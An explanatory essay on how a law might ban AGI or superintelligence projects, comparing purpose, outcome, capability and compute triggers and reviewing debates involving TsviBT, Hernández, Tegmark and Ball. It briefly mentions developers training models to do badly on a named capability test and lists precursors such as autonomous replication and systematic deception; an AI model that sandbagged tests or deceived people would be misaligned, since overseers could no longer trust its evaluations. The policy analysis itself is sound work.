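# Bans on projects aimed at AGI, and whether the law can target dangerous AI without a precise test

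## What can set off a legal ban: aims, outcomes, capabilities and computing power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across most or all of it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A legislature acting on such a call would have to state what it was banning. It might ban attempts to build AGI and leave investigators, regulators and courts to recognise them. Or it might base the ban on something an inspector can measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a score on a test.

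### How far the definitions differ

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. Definitions of AGI alone differ a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The charter of the AI company OpenAI uses similar wording. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and turns that comparison into a score. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

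These definitions set different standards. No well-educated adult can do most economically valuable work, since few people could work as even an accountant, a chemist and a translator. A system that did all three jobs but needed a huge number of examples to learn a fourth might meet RAND's definition and do badly on Chollet's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both Chollet's definition and the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human thinking is not general.

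The definition of AGI also affects when a ban would start to matter. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that people who share a definition still disagree about dates. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. A statute that used the term without defining it might therefore apply to products on sale today, or to nothing for most of a century.

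More evidence about what an AI system can do would not necessarily settle whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. "Human-level" is no more precise, because people differ in schooling, experience and tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) finds no agreed list of tasks on which to compare a machine with them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own working definition of AGI, so the companies that a ban would bind are also among the main sources of the vocabulary.

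### Four triggers and one project

A trigger is the fact that brings a project or system under a legal rule. A purpose-based trigger depends on what the people behind a project want it to achieve. An outcome-based trigger depends on the harm that a system causes or could cause. A capability threshold depends on what a system can do in tests, and a compute threshold depends on how many arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), went into training the system.

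A hypothetical company decides in January to build a system able to do any desk job a person can do, and its board approves a memo containing those words. The company trains the system from March to June, tests it over the summer, and releases it to customers in September. The following spring, a customer uses it to shut down a hospital's network.

A ban on trying to build AGI would apply in January, before any chips were running. The evidence would be the memo, along with the pitch to investors, job advertisements, emails and testimony from former employees. Courts regularly handle such evidence in fraud and conspiracy cases. But a rival could run the same training under a memo that describes the goal as "a better office assistant", and an investigator would then have to show that the memo was a cover or drop the case. Even with the first company's honest memo, someone would have to decide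 whether "any job a person can do at a desk" amounts to AGI.

Under a compute threshold the company knows where it stands by February, because it has to estimate the computation in order to budget for it. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

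That figure is between the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. The data centre's operator may be able to check it, and nobody needs to establish what the developer's board intended. But the figure doesn't measure how dangerous the system is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, describes training compute alone as a poor predictor of risk. Algorithms become more efficient, and developers have begun to spend more of their computation on running models after training. The working group would use compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter.

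*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes a more favourable view of compute, mainly because tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. It would keep compute as the primary trigger and use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time.

A capability threshold can apply only once there is something to test, which in the example means July, or the spring if an unfinished version is tested. The evidence is a set of test results that outsiders can reproduce if the company gives them access. Much depends on the choice of test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a moving threshold, which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. The invented company could fall on either side of it depending on what its competitors had released, and a system with poor general scores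 might still be dangerous in one field. If the law forbids building a system above a certain capability level, the company may not find out that it has broken the law until it has built one.

An outcome-based trigger that requires actual harm applies last, in the spring after release. Prosecutors would not need a definition of AGI, but they would have to show that the system brought down the hospital's network, and how much of the blame belongs to the company and how much to its customer. Acting afterwards can be good enough for harms that people recover from, and much of accident law works that way. It cannot address human extinction, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause. A legislature can make the trigger apply earlier by writing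 "could cause" in place of "causes", but then the evidence is a forecast on which experts disagree.

A legislature can use more than one trigger. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, forbids its parties to seek to develop superintelligence and prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

### Rules and standards

Each trigger can be written as a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with care", leaves the content to whoever judges the case. Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it", written about obscenity in 1964, is an extreme example of a standard. Purposes are usually written as standards and numbers as rules, but not always, as these invented clauses show.

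| Trigger | Written as a rule | Written as a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No company may name superintelligence as a goal in its charter and train AI models | No one may seek to build superintelligence |
| Outcome | A developer is liable if its system causes more than $100 million in damage | A developer is liable if its system causes grave public harm |
| Capability | No system may score above 90 per cent on a named test | No system may rival a person across most mental work |
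| Compute | No training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP | No training run may be dangerously large |

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the best-known economic account of the choice between the two. A legislature that writes a rule pays at the outset for the studies and hearings needed to decide where the line should go. A legislature that enacts a standard saves much of that expense, but everyone who wants to know whether a plan is lawful then has to work it out, usually with lawyers, and a court has to do so again if the case reaches it. Because the legislature pays for the drafting once and the cost of applying the law returns with each case, rules tend to make more sense for situations that recur often.

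An example with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose that a rule on AI training costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million each time somebody has to apply it, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million each time. After n applications the totals, in millions of dollars, are:

- rule: 20 + 0.1n
- standard: 2 + n

The rule and the standard cost the same at n = 20 applications. The standard is much cheaper for five applications ($7 million against $20.5 million), and the rule is much cheaper for a hundred ($30 million against $102 million). If the technology moves so fast that the legislature has to rewrite the rule three times, at $10 million each, the break-even point rises to about 53 applications. Rules can need rewriting this often. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical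 operations a second, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* records that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than to follow a standard whose content becomes clear only after they have acted. Few companies can afford the largest AGI training runs, so n is small, which favours a standard if only drafting costs count. But if a single wrong decision could be catastrophic, it matters a great deal that the company knows beforehand what the law requires. That favours a rule, provided the rule forbids the right thing.

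### Catching too much and too little

Following the literature on regulation, *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases the law should have covered. The same threshold can have both faults. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would stop an enormous model that only forecasts the weather, but allow a more dangerous one whose developers had found a way to train it with less computing power. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s is also under-inclusive. It bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

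Schuett also wants a legal definition to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. An imprecise law can be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. This is called the "void for vagueness" doctrine. Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI's central feature, its generality, would be precise enough, and suggests that lawmakers name capabilities that could lead to AGI. His example is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That wording is rather broad, since it seems to cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

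Schuett argues that leaving the definition to judges changes who has to solve the problem without making it easier. Courts cope with imprecise words in many other laws, but he answers that some words are vaguer than others. He concedes that legal tradition plays a part here, since lawyers from civil-law countries, himself included, tend to prefer definitions in statutes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that environmental policy exists even though nobody has settled the boundaries of "the environment", but argues that a duty that depends on the word "AGI" will be harder to apply to particular companies without covering too much or too little.

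A rule can be detailed. Kaplow treats when a law gets its content and how detailed that content is as separate questions. A compute limit with an exemption for weather models is still a rule, and a judge who applies a standard by looking at one or two facts will also draw crude distinctions.

### What the builder must have had in mind

A criminal offence usually combines an act with a state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Under the scheme that many American states took from the Model Penal Code of 1962, people act with purpose if they want the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they carry on despite seeing a substantial and unjustified risk of it. Strict liability offences don't require proof of any of these states of mind.

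The board in the example acted with purpose. The engineer who schedules its chips may not care whether the work leads to AGI, but she has read the memo, so she helps knowing the board's aim. Suppose the rival wants only an office assistant, but its own forecasters put the chance of reaching human level at one in five. If it goes ahead anyway, a prosecutor could call that reckless. A company that exceeds a strict-liability limit of 10^25 FLOP because it miscounted its chips has still broken the law.

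An offence that requires an intent to build AGI would not cover people who build it by accident, and it gives a defence to those who do not disclose their aims. A recklessness standard covers more people, but the prosecutor must specify what the defendant risked causing, which brings back the problem of definition. Strict liability is the easiest to prove because it requires no evidence of what the defendant intended or knew, but many people think it unfair to imprison someone for an honest mistake, so it best suits clear rules and modest penalties. A measurable trigger, such as a compute limit, still leaves open which mental state the law should require, since a legislature could punish only those who knowingly exceed the limit.

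### When people aim at the measure

A legal threshold that works well when it is enacted may work badly later. In the 1990s, ordinary computers exceeded the American export limit simply because they got faster. In other cases, people change their behaviour because of the threshold. A measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made it about monetary policy in the 1970s.

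Leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, who attribute this partly to test questions leaking into training data and to developers optimising for the score. A capability ban would instead give developers a reason to score low, and they might train a model to do badly on the named test or avoid running the test at all. Under a compute limit of 10^25 FLOP, they could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 and make up the difference with computation after training. Outside checks are therefore important. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York policy on AI as a warning that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

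Companies can word their documents to hide their purpose, just as they can game a numerical threshold. Once investigators search charters for the word "superintelligence", company lawyers will remove it. But a firm that needs investors to fund its aim and engineers to pursue it will find it harder to keep that aim out of every email, pitch and job interview.

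## The argument over banning AGI without defining it

In March 2024 the pseudonymous blogger TsviBT asked, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, how the law might single out AGI projects by their aims. He imagined a government with enough political support to stop research that might permanently hand control of the future to machines. He said he knew "roughly nothing about policy", and he set aside measures that only slow AI as a whole, such as restricting chip exports, inspecting large computing clusters or testing commercial systems. He wanted a ban on research aimed at making something "more capable in general than humanity", and suggested making it a crime to write an AGI, to pay people to write one or to conspire to do so.

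He had already asked five to ten people the question, some of whom had worked on policies against AI catastrophe, and all said they had not thought about it. He supposed they saw no political support for such a ban. He thought a worked-out proposal would be useful anyway, partly because it would give researchers who felt locked in a race a way out they could agree on.

### Hidden intentions and imperfect enforcement

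TsviBT doubted that the lack of a definition ruled out a ban, because courts already judge things nobody can observe. For a killing to be murder, the killer must have intended it and must not have had reasonable grounds to think his own life was in danger. Juries decide both questions from circumstantial evidence. He asked why they couldn't also decide whether someone was trying to write an AGI.

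The comparison with murder addresses the difficulty of proving intent, but not the difficulty of defining AGI. Jurors in a murder trial may argue for days over what the defendant intended, but they rarely dispute that the victim is dead. Jurors in an AGI trial would have to decide both what the engineers wanted to build and whether it would have been AGI. TsviBT recognized part of this problem and wanted a definition broad enough to include a "generalist scientist tool-AI", good at thinking and bad at acting, which a company might say it was making. He proposed replacing "AGI" with "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality", but a court would still have to decide what counts as "full generality".

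He also argued that a ban could work even if people were able to evade it, because most researchers want to publish their ideas and do work their society regards as good or at least harmless. If the FBI believed it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, that might deter people even if agents had to find some loosely related crime to charge. He compared this with computer crime, where he presumed that fewer students break into their school's grades database than would if it were legal, but noted that there is "tons of piracy". A ban that worked only as well as the ban on piracy would be useless if a single successful project were enough to cause a disaster. It would work better against projects that need hundreds of salaried engineers and billions of dollars, because those people have careers to protect. Charging people with a lesser offence when the real objection is to their research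 would deter them, but nobody else would learn from the charges what the law forbids.

### Hernández's case for precise thresholds

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer by training who now does legal research on AI safety, replied in September 2025 on the forum LessWrong. Her post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, mainly criticized proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a rule defined by that outcome cannot apply until the extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

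The law can act before harm occurs. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, for example. But they have a breath test and decades of accident statistics, and a court deciding which AI systems could cause extinction would have neither. The objection also doesn't apply to TsviBT's ban on projects aimed at AGI, which would apply before any harm occurred.

Hernández also replied to him that ordinary law can tolerate fuzzy definitions because society survives the mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic, but civilisation carries on. Many ordinary crimes also carry prison sentences, which discourage people from coming close to breaking the law. She expected an AGI ban to look more like the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and manipulative systems, and punishes violations mainly with fines. The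 prohibition covers selling these systems, putting them into service or using them, so a company can still build one internally. She thought companies under such a law would treat fines as a business expense.

Her other worry was that companies do as much as the letter of the law allows. Multinationals arrange their affairs to owe far less tax than lawmakers intended, and can show audited books to prove that this is legal. She wrote that they get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what they try, and that the world could not risk an AGI ban being "80% avoided".

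She therefore wanted strict liability for any developer whose system crossed a threshold for precursors, meaning capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. Her examples were autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception. She modeled this on nuclear treaties, which she said set limits on things like kilograms of plutonium. If people worried about AI did not produce such thresholds, she expected policymakers to use computing power instead and company lawyers to find a way around that limit.

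The legal precedents she gave support part of this. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Under European product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. American export controls penalise supplying restricted software without a licence, regardless of intent. These laws show that liability does not always require harm or fault. But courts and regulators decide case by case what counts as "adequate" security or a "defective" product, so these laws do not show that such liability needs a bright line.

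Her example thresholds would also need more detail. Someone would have to decide how much money or computing power an AI system must acquire to cross a threshold, and how often it must deceive people before the deception counts as systematic. She also wanted penalties strong enough to change companies' incentives, but strict liability is hard to defend when the penalty could close a company or send its directors to prison.

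### What the commenters proposed instead

TsviBT, apparently one of the first to respond, thanked Hernández and suggested that somebody fund legal experts to work out a viable ban with AI alignment researchers. She replied that she agreed with the ideas in his post. Others were less sure that she had described the problem correctly. One commenter asked whether anyone really defined AGI in terms of extinction, since most proposals the commenter had heard restricted computing power. The commenter cited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes forbidding people to own more than eight top-of-the-line AI chips. Hernández conceded that her claim had probably been too broad and said she had been thinking of advocates and campaigners. She accepted that a limit on chips was at least tractable, though people could get round it.

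Another commenter wanted to start with a definition that was too broad and narrow it later. The commenter argued that nobody knows where the dangerous line is, so the law should at first allow only AI that obviously poses no risk of extinction, and allow more as understanding improves. Waiting for an accurate definition is also risky, because developers get closer to the line in the meantime and the industry's lobby may grow stronger. The commenter admitted that precise regulations are generally more likely to pass. Hernández agreed that nobody could wait for a perfect definition, and said she had wanted to help people think more clearly about the problem.

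A longer exchange began with a comment about the former American ban on "assault weapons". The commenter wrote that lawmakers wanted fewer gun deaths, but many of the ban's prohibitions depended on whether a rifle looked military. Some hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful than banned ones. For superintelligence, the commenter preferred that the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden acts, backed by the threat of a joint military strike, and add that any new method missing from the list was "forbidden, too".

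Hernández replied that this was "actually how it fails". People who had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had told her that the drafts grew weaker after each round of comments from the large AI companies that were supposed to sign it. The code was voluntary, and she expected the pressure on a binding law to be worse. She also expected companies to tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever wording survived.

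The commenter answered with a story about a drug company that plans to make Ebola spread through the air. Its head of biosafety has just resigned in disgust, and its lawyers have found gaps in the regulations. A regulator who wanted to survive would ask how to contain the laboratory, whether or not the company had complied with the fine print. The commenter added that specific rules were hard to write because nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence. Physicists in the 1930s could see that nuclear fission was dangerous, but they could not have drafted regulations for centrifuges. If superintelligence turned out to come from scale, governments could cap training runs. If it came from better algorithms, the commenter's only advice was "Hug your kids." Hernández welcomed capping training runs and controlling data centres, and said the discussion had given her more respect for specialists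 in international policy.

She had also cited the assault weapons ban, but to make the opposite point. When a different commenter suggested that campaigners did not need a lawyer's precision, she replied that the ban was workable because it listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. She and her critic were both right. A gun shop could tell which rifles the law prohibited, but the list was a poor guide to which rifles were dangerous.

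The most sweeping proposal was to treat anything as AGI unless it was a "Verifiably Incapable System". A system could qualify by being trained only on narrow data such as protein structures, by staying below a limit on one kind of training, or by getting approval from a single governing body. Someone objected that by the same logic a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon, since it contains traces of nuclear material. Another commenter thought it was easy to rule out most things as nuclear weapons, such as anything that existed in 1925 or weighs less than a kilogram. The reply was that physicists can safely measure the critical mass of uranium, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AGI. If that is right, the proposal would clear an AI model trained only on protein structures, but most general-purpose models would need approval.

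One commenter questioned whether punishment after the fact would come too late. If human-level AGI arrived before the superintelligence that could kill everyone, they argued, a government that detected the first AGI and fined its maker "into oblivion" might still prevent the catastrophe. Hernández replied that they should start by defining AGI. The suggestion works only if the gap between AGI and superintelligence is long enough for an investigation. The commenter agreed that one of the biggest risks of AGI was that people would use it to build superintelligence. Another commenter, in Tokyo, thought a determined enough regulator could make vague lines work, as Japan's tax authority does. Hernández answered that companies would move their most dangerous work to other countries.

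### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month later, the public campaign for a ban took the vaguer course. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The one-sentence statement, given in full in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

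Superintelligence here meant AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories did not say how anyone would measure this, who would declare a scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. They also read the sentence in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed it, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that he took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. He thought it was worth establishing that many people held this view, without asking for a particular policy yet. Another signatory, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply asked for adequate safety measures.

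Mowshowitz's reading is close to a legal standard, but it would be hard to apply. Many people contribute to a large AI system, and a prosecutor would have to identify whose contribution was the proximate cause of something that did not yet exist.

### Tegmark and Ball on what a law would have to define

In November 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement on the podcast Doom Debates. His opponent was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* includes the recording and a transcript.

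Ball's first objection was that a statute banning superintelligence would have to define it, and he thought any plausible definition would prohibit things people want. His example was an AI system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences and become better than any person at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. In practice, he said, legislators would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because GPT-7 sounded too frightening. He added that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. A ban would therefore leave that work to whichever group the government had authorised, and Ball thought such a monopoly might also be dangerous.

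Tegmark answered that the law would be easy to write and need not define superintelligence. Governments could treat AI as they treat medicines. If plausible experts thought a system might cause harm, its maker would have to convince independent scientists before release that it would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the US government. The requirements would rise with the risk, so translation software would face almost none. He compared this with thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said it would have been foolish to ban medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. Regulators instead make companies run trials and report all the side effects. Tegmark wrongly said that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration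 (FDA) had refused to approve it, and most of the victims were in other countries, so the true history supports his argument better than his version does.

Tegmark's proposal uses an outcome-based trigger but avoids Hernández's objection about timing, because the company has to address the harms before it releases anything. Officials would still have to judge which systems belonged in the highest risk class and how much evidence was enough. A check before release would also come too late to prevent any serious damage a system did during training or internal testing, whereas the statement Tegmark was defending would prohibit development as well as release.

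Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard, not for proof that its aeroplane will never crash. Tegmark replied that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But engineers understand how reactors fail, and Tegmark expected that no company could yet make such a case for superintelligence. He said that would be fine, even if companies needed 20 years to make one. His safety standard would therefore work as a ban on superintelligence. It could also stop Ball's benign GPT-7 if its maker could not prove that it was benign.

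Ball was less troubled by the vagueness of a test than by how much it might cover. He gave the example of a law requiring the nine Supreme Court justices to vote publicly on whether each new AI model was likely to take over the world. The justices would have a narrow question to answer, but no definition of superintelligence or numerical threshold to apply. Ball would not support such a law, but he wouldn't be particularly worried about it, because he expected the justices to find an ordinary advanced model safe. He was worried about a panel of interest groups with a broader mandate, which might block a useful system because it threatened jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

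Tegmark also defended the statement's vague wording as a feature, comparing it with early calls for laws against child sexual abuse material. An opponent could have asked at what age a child becomes an adult, but once most people agreed that there should be a law, experts settled the details. He thought AGI could be defined, and had helped write the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that measures it with a score. He said that GPT-4 had scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Ball wanted something more specific. He had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower one a year later, after OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that AI which reasons step by step could help someone make a virus. He said that if people worried about extinction could devise a test for the danger they feared, the companies would probably run it without a law. In his closing statement, he said that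 Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

### Do catastrophic stakes call for precision?

Hernández's argument against fuzzy definitions depends on the claim that society cannot survive mistakes about AGI. That claim supports a law that very rarely lets a dangerous project go ahead. It supports a precise law only if precise laws let fewer dangerous projects go ahead than fuzzy ones do.

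Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers propose 100 large AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. Forbidding a harmless project harms society by 1 unit, and allowing a dangerous one harms it by L units on average. The government has three ways to write the law. It can set a numerical limit, which misses some dangerous projects because their developers find ways to stay under it. It can adopt a broad standard and make each developer show that its project is safe. Or it can adopt the same standard but have to prove in court that a project is dangerous.

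| Law | Dangerous projects allowed | Harmless projects forbidden | Total cost | Cost if L = 5 | Cost if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | 3 | 5 | 3L + 5 | 20 | 3,005 |
| Broad standard, developer must prove safety | 1 | 35 | L + 35 | 40 | 1,035 |
| Broad standard, government must prove danger | 5 | 10 | 5L + 10 | 35 | 5,010 |

When the stakes are modest, the numerical limit produces the smallest total loss, mainly because it stops so few harmless projects. It produces the same loss as the broad standard with the burden on developers when 3L + 5 = L + 35, or L = 15. Above that, the broad standard produces a smaller loss, and its advantage grows with the stakes. This is the reverse of what Hernández concluded. But if the government has to prove danger, the numerical limit is better at every value of L, and higher stakes widen the gap. In this example, who has to prove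 the case matters more than whether the law contains a number.

Ball and Tegmark would put very different values on L. Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.01 per cent, though according to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI remained unregulated. Both figures were for the whole world, but if they applied to each dangerous project and a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units, Ball's figure would make L equal to 1. The loss would then be 8 units under the numerical limit, 36 under the broad standard with the burden on developers, and 10 with no ban. Someone who accepted these numbers would see little benefit in any ban and would have good reason to fear a broad one.

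Adding up the losses makes little sense on Tegmark's figure, because civilisation can end only once. The chance of escaping catastrophe is 10 per cent if one dangerous project goes ahead and 0.1 per cent if three do. None of the three laws would be good enough, which is what Hernández meant by saying that the world could not risk a ban that was 80 per cent avoided. The commenter who wanted a list of forbidden acts with a general prohibition behind it had a better answer for this case. If the law included both the numerical limit and the broad standard, a project could go ahead only if neither covered it. If the limit happened to cover the one dangerous project that the standard did not, no dangerous project would go ahead, and the law would forbid at most 40 harmless ones.

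Narrowing a broad definition later can also change the result. Suppose the government eventually allows 30 of the 35 harmless projects that it stopped under the broad standard, and each delay loses 0.3 units. The loss from stopping harmless projects falls from 35 units to 14, and the broad standard produces a smaller total loss than the numerical limit once L exceeds 4.5. This assumes that the government does narrow the definition, and Ball doubted that regulators correct themselves so easily. He complained that the FDA still tests drugs on large populations although many diseases now seem to need treatments tailored to the patient, and that the businesses that run the trials have an interest in keeping the current system. Some losses would also be permanent, since relaxing the ban can't help a patient who has already died waiting for a cure.

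Hernández's stronger argument is that vague wording gives companies' lawyers room to argue. A court that resolves doubts in favour of the accused will then let more dangerous projects through. But lawyers can also plan around precise wording, and tax law, her main example of avoidance, is extremely detailed. She predicted that companies would avoid limits on computing power in the same way. A precise threshold is safer than a broad standard only if developers cannot build dangerous AI while staying under it.

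## Companies that say they are building superintelligence: how a ban on aims would work

A developer can get around a numerical limit by building a dangerous system that falls below it. A law against trying to build AGI has no such limit, but prosecutors have to prove what a developer is trying to do. They could start with company websites, where several of the largest developers stated this aim in late 2026.

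### What the developers say they want

OpenAI says in its 2018 charter that it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter was still on its website in June 2026. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company calls superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" and promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh was still quoting that promise in October 2026, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

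Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In a staff memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he wrote that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". A month later he said much the same publicly in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He repeated the aim when Meta released its quarterly results in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who runs the lab, warned in November that superintelligence was very close.

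Microsoft began working on superintelligence late because its contract with OpenAI had restricted it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI research of its own and also capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Even between business partners, then, the contract did not rely only on banning an aim. Once free of these restrictions, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the team is working towards "humanist superintelligence", which he expects to be limited in its autonomy and mostly specific to one field, such as medical diagnosis. He rejects talk of a race to AGI.

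These companies don't all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, promises "superintelligence beyond human capacity", but his own AI agent's tasks include monitoring his sleep and planning recipes to bake with his daughter. Goldman and Kahn call superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now. A company's use of the word helps a prosecutor only if the company uses it in the statutory sense. OpenAI's charter gives a definition that a court could compare with the statutory one. Microsoft's lawyers would say that a very good diagnostic program is not superintelligence.

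OpenAI's most recent statement would be harder to use. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company says it must continue building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added in a post that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. A prosecutor could present this as proof that OpenAI expects to build such systems, and the defence as a call for restraint.

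Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose usually still counts as a purpose. A burglar who will steal only if nobody is at home intends to steal. But the code makes an exception when the condition removes the harm the law exists to prevent, and a company that would build superintelligence only if it were safe could claim that exception. To stop such a company, a legislature would have to state in the law that a promise of safety is no defence.

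### TsviBT's three offences

The three offences that TsviBT suggested (writing an AGI, paying someone to write one and conspiring to write one) would each need different evidence.

To convict someone of writing an AGI, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant wrote the program, that it is an AGI and, in most versions of such a law, that the defendant meant it to be one. The evidence would be the program, its test results and its training records. The AGI would already exist by then, so prosecution for this offence would often come too late.

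The law of attempt allows an earlier charge. Under the Model Penal Code, people who mean to commit a crime are guilty of attempting it once they take a "substantial step" towards it, and the step must strongly corroborate their intention. Buying 10,000 chips would probably not be enough, because companies also buy chips to run chatbots. Buying them under a research plan that ends in AGI might be enough, and the company could then be charged at about the time training begins. It could not defend itself by showing that its method would never have worked. The Code judges defendants by the facts as they believed them to be, so a man who shoots into an empty bed, thinking his enemy is asleep in it, is guilty of attempted murder. The court could therefore leave aside whether current methods can produce AGI, but it would still have to decide whether the system the engineers had in mind met the statute's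 definition.

The offence of paying someone to make AGI, which TsviBT limited to jobs whose descriptions explicitly mention it, is the easiest to prove. A prosecutor needs a payroll record and a job description, and if the statute lists the forbidden words, nobody has to judge what counts as AGI. The law could apply from the first payday, before the company owns any chips. It might cover nearly everyone at Safe Superintelligence, which says it recruits people to focus on superintelligence "and nothing else". But a company can quickly rewrite its job descriptions to avoid the forbidden words. A carelessly drafted law would also cover people who work on safety. Anthropic has a team that studies how to control a future superintelligence, and its job descriptions could easily contain that word.

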